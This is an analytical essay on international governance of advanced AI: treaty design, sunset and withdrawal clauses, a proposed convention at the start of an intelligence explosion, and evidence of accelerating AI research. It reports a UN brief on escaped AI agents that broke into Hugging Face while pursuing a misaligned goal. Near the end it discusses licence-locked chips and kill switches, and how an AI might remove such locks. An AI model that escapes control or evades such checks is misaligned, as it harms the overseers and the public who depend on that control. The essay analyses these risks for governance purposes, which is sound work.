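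No system of voting weights gives a vote to people who don't yet exist, but some countries have appointed someone to speak for them. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine bills, but it didn't refill the post after the first term ended in 2006. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but can't block their decisions. An AI project could copy either model. A representative with real power to delay decisions would be more useful, but probably also more likely to be abolished.

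### A club of democracies

The strongest practical reason to start with a coalition of democracies is that the United States might agree to it. A global vote would require the United States to give up far more power, and Forethought fears that pressing for one would make the country more likely to act alone. Forethought also argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, and that each member would insist on checks because it feared the others.

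But a country can be a democracy when it joins and stop being one later. South Korea, one of the nine proposed founders, came close in December 2024. The greater danger is that the United States might become authoritarian, because its partners would have only a minority of the votes.

Leaving out China creates a different problem, because a country that expects a hostile coalition to take over the world has strong reasons to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres. Forethought proposes reducing this danger by inviting China to join as a non-founding member, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to accept. Countries that stayed outside but kept to limits on training would get a share of the profits and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

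China would probably refuse these terms. It would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and the United States would have most of the votes. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it expected to be outvoted in the same way. The commitment problem would also apply to the promise about sovereignty.

A better compromise might give China a veto over a few questions and no say in the rest. The project could, for example, adopt a rule against using its AI to attack or subvert any country, which members could change only if China and a group of poorer states agreed. China would have no control over research or security, so it couldn't slow the work or learn the most sensitive secrets. This extends Forethought's idea about allies to a rival. China would still need some way to check that the AI followed the rule, and the tools for that aren't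 ready.

### One ruler, many people or everyone

Forethought also argues that a club of democracies would capture most of the benefit of global democracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

Counting people this way proves little by itself, since it also implies that going from one dictator to a junta of ten is worth as much as going from 800 million voters to 8 billion. The claim is more convincing if the variety of moral views is what matters. Suppose 1% of humanity holds some important view. A randomly chosen ruler would have a 99% chance of not holding it. The chance that nobody holds it falls to about 37% in a random group of 100 people and to less than 1 in 20,000 in a group of 1,000, so almost all the gain in variety comes while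 the group is still small.

But the citizens of nine rich countries aren't a random sample of humanity. The proposed founders have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. A view that is common in India or Nigeria might have a few million supporters among the founders' citizens and still lose every vote. Outsiders' interests are at even greater risk. If a policy benefited each insider by 10 units and harmed each of the other 7.4 billion people by 2, it would do about twice as much harm as good, and the insiders might still vote for it.

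Britain was a democracy in 1943, when a famine in Bengal killed up to 3 million people. Indians had no vote for the government in London, which was slow to send grain. One-party rule in China led to a famine about ten times as deadly, so going from one ruler to many may well matter more than going from many to everyone. But Bengal shows that the second step can still save millions of lives. Forethought's argument is a good reason to accept a coalition if the alternative is a dictator, but a poor reason not to extend the vote to everyone.

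### What the United Nations can do

The UN gives every country a seat in its discussions about AI, but no power over the companies or governments that build it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 independent experts from all regions. In its preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, it warned that it may be too late to act on the evidence about AI by the time that evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief on how OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, according to the United Nations'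 *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

The brief came out two months after OpenAI revealed the incident, which is fast for the UN. It also gave countries without their own AI laboratories an assessment that no company or great power had written. But the panel can't order a company to do anything, and its influence depends on its reputation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that such a body has to be close enough to politics to be useful and independent enough to be believed. He warns that institutions that lose this balance lose their authority.

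Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Dialogue in July. In September, its co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Before then, the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to look for "common understandings" among governments on what to prioritise. Any they find won't be binding, and the US government has already said it opposes global governance of AI.

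### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. By November, the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), but the United States is not among them.

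Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. It is meant to train people, coordinate national rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Every member, including China, would have one vote on its council. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founders take part, a meeting needs 26 of them, and 18 votes could then carry a decision.

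Formal equality among members may do little to limit China's influence. China hosts the headquarters and has far more AI to offer than any other member, so a small country that relied on Chinese models and training might hesitate to vote against it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from a European standards project in China, asks whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* suggests that WAICO may help China mainly by building a group of countries that supports its positions at the UN. It adds that sudden changes in American policy, such as the brief licensing of foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the steadier partner.

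WAICO has done little because it doesn't legally exist yet. Three countries must ratify the agreement before it does, and China became the first on November 6. Magliveras points out that with only three members, WAICO would be close to a bilateral arrangement, since two would be enough to hold a meeting. The agreement also gives WAICO no inspectors comparable to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, argues for a stronger version that could harmonise safety standards and monitor whether countries comply. China would then have to let other members examine its laboratories, which it hasn't offered to do.

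### Middle powers and the chip supply chain

Middle powers, such as Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands, have influence abroad but can't match the United States or China. Several have tried to use that influence by hosting AI summits, including South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in February 2026. The declarations from these summits aren't binding, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the one from Paris.

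Their control over parts of the chip supply chain looks more powerful. Forethought suggests that a group of democracies could agree on its demands first, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat negotiations, and then ask Washington for a share of control over AGI. If Washington refused, the democracies could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI".

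A chip embargo would work slowly. If a fifth of a country's chips wear out each year, it would still have 90% of them six months after supplies stopped. An embargo would keep the country's stock of chips from growing, which matters a great deal over several years, but the effect might come too late in an intelligence explosion that lasted months. The middle powers would therefore have to make their demands early, when they would seem least reasonable. A rival project would be slower still. Europeans founded Airbus in 1970, and it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003.

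Great powers can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within about seven weeks. So far the Dutch position in advanced chips has mostly served American policy, because the Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019 under pressure from Washington.

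### Sharing the benefits

Countries without a vote might still get a share of the gains. Forethought's plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every UN member qualified, Kenya would receive about $600 million, or $11 a person, and India about $9 billion, or just over $6 a person. These sums would be useful to a poor country but would do little to compensate workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

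The payments could also stop. The project would decide which countries were in good standing, so a government that criticised it might fear losing its money and its access to AI. Anthropic's customers abroad suddenly lost access in June. Current programmes are far more modest. The Shanghai conference in July offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a summary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

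A country is safer with benefits that nobody can take back, such as trained engineers, data centres on its own territory, and copies of models that it can run without permission. The project would rightly be reluctant to hand over its most dangerous models, but it could release older ones once it had tested them. Outsiders would then keep some ability to check what the project told them, even without a vote.

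## How can rules be written so that they can be changed later?

Countries with little say in an AI project could accept its first rules more easily if they knew they would have a chance to reopen them. Lawyers can write that chance into a law or treaty in several ways, which differ mainly in who must act before a rule changes and what happens if nobody acts.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. This favours the rule's opponents, who only have to prevent a renewal. Suppose renewing an American law takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing. The law then has a 34% chance of surviving.

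In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, about the time it would take for half of the adults then alive to die. James Madison replied that people would have little respect for a constitution that was always about to expire, and that the country might be left without a government if factions couldn't agree on a new one.

An expiry date in a law can force a legislature to decide whether to keep it. When Congress debated the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in May 2015, the section of law the programme relied on was due to expire on June 1, so its supporters could not simply wait for the scandal over Snowden's leaks to fade.

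Renewal can also become routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one on November 14, 1979, after Iranian students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year since, along with dozens of later ones. Each renewal requires only the president's signature. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling undermined that procedure, and the president can now veto the attempt. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

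A sunset clause on a power is worth little if the person who holds the power can renew it alone. The law behind US export controls expired in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Presidents declared emergencies and used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until 2018, when Congress passed the permanent law that now covers AI chips.

Expiry dates are riskier for limits on dangerous activities than for government powers, so the two need different treatment. A legislature can restore a surveillance power that lapses by accident, but if a limit on training dangerous models lapses, a company may use the gap to release one that nobody can recall. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026 with no successor.

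The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states limit how long an agreement lasts, despite the burden of renegotiating, when they can't predict who will gain more from it. A longer term means fewer negotiations but lets the division of gains drift further from what each side expected. Suppose the annual loss from this drift starts at zero and rises by 1 each year, while each new negotiation adds a loss of 50. The average loss per year over a term of T years is then T/2 + 50/T, which is lowest when T is ten. If AI made the loss from drift grow ten times as fast, the best term would fall to just over three years.

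### Scheduled reviews

A review requires the parties to meet and reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force if they can't agree. Reviews therefore favour whoever is content with the current rule. The conference to review the UN Charter never met, and the last three reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed without any consequence for the countries that blocked them.

Reviews can still lead to small improvements. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have used their reviews to agree to exchange information about their laboratories every year, though the exchanges aren't binding.

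*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposes a treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence and be reviewed every three years. Three years may be too long. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then by the first review a training run at the legal limit would match one that needs about 23 times as much compute today. The supplement says the interval may have to be shorter, and its treaty doesn't rely on reviews to keep the limits up to date.

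A review has more force when it coincides with an expiry date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did in 1995.

### Withdrawal terms

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave while the rule continues for the others. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. States joined such treaties far more often than they left, but withdrawals were common enough to show that exit is an ordinary part of international law. Helfer argues that an exit clause makes states more willing to join and to accept demanding terms. The clause also lets a dissatisfied member use the threat of leaving in negotiations.

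A threat to leave an AI treaty is most effective when it comes from a country the others can't do without. The other members would probably reopen the terms if the United States threatened to leave, but they might not if Kenya did.

Most withdrawal clauses require notice, so that the remaining members have time to respond. North Korea showed how a state can get around this. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it said that it was leaving after all and needed only one more day. A better clause would require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

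Like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the treaty in the supplement would require a year's notice before withdrawal. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. According to the supplement, this goes further than any known earlier treaty. Countries might not join on such terms.

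### Amendment thresholds

A high threshold for amending a rule favours whoever benefits from the original text, because more people must agree to change it. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) covers national constitutions written since 1789 and finds a typical lifespan of 19 years, the same term Jefferson had proposed. Constitutions tended to last longer when they were fairly easy to amend, when more groups had taken part in making them, and when they were more detailed. A country that can't amend its constitution may replace it instead, so making a rule very hard to change can shorten its life. This evidence is correlational, and stable countries may also find it easier to write flexible constitutions.

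A supermajority rule meant to restrain the majority also gives less protection if one party can reach the threshold alone. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. It then wrote a new constitution without the opposition's support and put many ordinary policies into laws that needed a two-thirds vote to change. A later government with a smaller majority could not reverse those policies on its own.

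*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let any single country block an amendment to its main text, which is the highest possible threshold. If the treaty had 100 members and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a good amendment, the amendment would pass only 37% of the time.

Technical limits, such as how much computing power a training run may use, would be much easier to change. The head of the treaty's agency could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no veto.

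The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that a treaty can let some rules change faster than others. A two-thirds majority of members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members without each having to ratify them. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by about 1998. By 1992 they had agreed to stop using almost all of them by 1996. An AI treaty might let a simple majority tighten a limit but require two-thirds to loosen it, because loosening it by mistake would be harder to undo.

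Rules that allow emergency exemptions need to specify what happens to an exemption if nobody reviews it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes an exemption in which an auditor could let a company use one named version of a model early to respond to an attack. A legislature or standards body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time. If that body did nothing, the safer default would be for the permission to end.

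### Automatic restoration of penalties

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a clause that reversed the usual effect of a Security Council veto. Any country in the deal could complain to the Council that another was seriously breaking it. The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain or France, acting alone, could restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not stop it.

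Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on August 28, 2025. On September 19 only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so nobody needed a veto to bring them back. The sanctions returned at the end of the month. The power to restore them was due to expire on October 18, which gave the Europeans a reason to act before then.

Automatic restoration favours the accuser, and it makes a promise easier to trust because the penalty doesn't depend on a new agreement. But Russia and China, which both trade with Iran, refused to recognise the returned sanctions. The sanctions also didn't restore inspectors' access that year to the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. States can also disagree about who has the right to restore sanctions. When the United States tried to do so in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that it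 had lost that right by leaving the deal two years earlier.

An AI treaty could apply the same design to chip exports. If a member credibly accused another of training a forbidden model, exports to the accused country would stop after 30 days unless a council voted to continue them. This would work only while the accused country needed foreign chips. The treaty could discourage false accusations by requiring the accuser to accept an inspection of its own data centres.

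### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

These clauses all depend on an existing rule, but many of the questions that AI may raise have none. MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes a way to write the rules later, when more is known. Governments would define a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when the world had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic data as guidelines.

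The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at that point and hosting a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

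MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough for political leaders to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting. But it should also come before one country is far stronger than the rest, while other countries can still threaten retaliation or refuse to supply equipment.

He accepts that the United States would probably still make most of the decisions, because it would be less likely to agree to a more equal plan. The United States would have a selfish reason to take part, since the convention would make theft, supply cuts and a pre-emptive attack less likely. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work past the threshold unless the United States kept its promise. That threat would weaken as AI took over more of their work.

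A commenter on the proposal worries that governments might declare an intelligence explosion that isn't happening, or neglect gradual dangers while waiting for one that never comes. The commenter also notes that countries might make larger concessions because they don't expect to have to honour them. This could help get an agreement signed, but it would also give countries a reason to back out when the threshold was reached.

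### Whether the threshold has arrived

Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it sees or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models had done.

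Five days earlier, METR had published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

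The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also estimates how much faster the company's researchers must be working:

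1. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and the growth of computing power stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
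3. Each further improvement is harder to find, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. These reports are weak evidence, because METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, found that a similar staff survey was of little use for judging the level of risk. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

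MacAskill's threshold has no exact definition, so nobody can prove that the world has crossed it. But the two conditions he set for its timing roughly hold. AI can already help with research and drafting, and the United States still depends on foreign chip factories. The evidence seems strong enough to call a convention, though not to conclude that an intelligence explosion is under way. Suppose missing the last good chance to negotiate would be 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary one-month pause. Governments should then call the convention if they put the probability that this is the last good chance above 5%. They could not call such conventions often, because few countries would pause for a third or fourth false alarm.

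### Who would declare it

Anthropic is poorly placed to declare for everyone whether the threshold has been crossed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's investigation, so it had reasons both to impress investors and to avoid alarming regulators. Its record is also mixed. In August it told the public that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic has also admitted that it noticed at least one past acceleration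 only afterwards.

METR is more independent, but it depends on companies for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the removal means the public can't check the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should subpoena the full evidence.

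The panel in MacAskill's plan would need the same access to every leading company, including those that don't volunteer it. It would also need a voting rule. Suppose the world has crossed the threshold, and each of nine experts, judging independently, has a 70% chance of recognising this. The panel would declare the threshold crossed about 90% of the time if a simple majority were enough, but only 46% of the time if seven experts had to agree.

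A government that wanted to avoid the pause could withhold information from the panel or leave its seats empty. The drafters could guard against this by reversing the default, as the Iran deal did. The pause would begin on a fixed date unless the panel had seen the companies' data and certified that the threshold was not close, which would give companies and governments a reason to cooperate.

### Whether a month is enough

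Delegates have rarely agreed on anything this large in a month. The San Francisco conference took two months to write the UN Charter after the great powers had settled the veto, and Intelsat's members took about two years to replace their interim terms. MacAskill expects governments to do most of the drafting before the convention, and delegates could extend it. A month might be enough to adopt a short interim treaty and agree on a longer pause, but probably not to settle who owns space or what rights digital minds have.

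The United States would risk little by pausing for a month. If it leads China by six to nine months, it would give up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead, or none of it if Chinese companies also paused. A full pause would be stricter than Amodei's proposed wait between models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put that wait into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project and found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and 14-day waits by about 37 days.

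In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead, Lifland thinks it probably requires an international deal. On that view, a month is far too short to make AI safe, but it could be used to negotiate the longer slowdown.

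### When the holder of power won't obey

MacAskill also considers the objection that the convention's treaties would have no force, because the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore them. Every clause meant to take effect later has the same problem. An expiry date, for example, matters only if others can still make the holder of power obey when it arrives.

In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without its consent. The law had a sunset clause that would end this power after four years. But by 1937 every member of parliament owed their seat to the Nazis, so nobody was left who could use the clause. Parliament renewed the law that year and again in 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it himself by decree.

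Suppose keeping its power is worth 100 to an AI project. Its partners could impose losses of 150 if it refused to give that power up, but this falls by 20% a year, to 120 after one year and 96 after two. The project would give up its power if the expiry date came after one year, but not if it came after two. The project's term in power therefore has to be shorter than the time it needs to become independent of its partners, and an intelligence explosion could make that time very short.

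Forethought wants the first AGI project to have explicitly interim terms, partly because people could use AGI to design better permanent ones. But the project would control that AGI, so its partners would need comparable systems of their own to check whether the AGI's advice favoured the project.

They would also need to keep control of something essential to the project. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Withholding a renewal would work much faster than a chip embargo, because the project would need its partners' consent every month rather than only on the expiry date. The supplement also mentions installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, and placing important machines in third countries that could seize them. All of these measures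 could fail if the project learned to remove the locks or make its own chips. They could also tempt a partner to threaten a shutdown over an unrelated dispute.

Control of armed force has to stay dispersed too. If the host government's military AI obeyed the project's board, a court could not enforce an order for the board to hand over control. The board would have more reason to comply if the armed forces answered to a legislature and used AI from several suppliers, because they might then enforce the order. Foreign partners would need forces that the project's AI could not disable, which may be hard to guarantee if that AI is superintelligent.

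The project also has to share access to its models, despite the risk of theft and misuse. It could give several governments and independent auditors secure access to the same models it uses, without letting them copy the weights. If the project cut off that access before the interim terms ended, its partners would be warned early and could withhold the next chip licences while the project still needed them.
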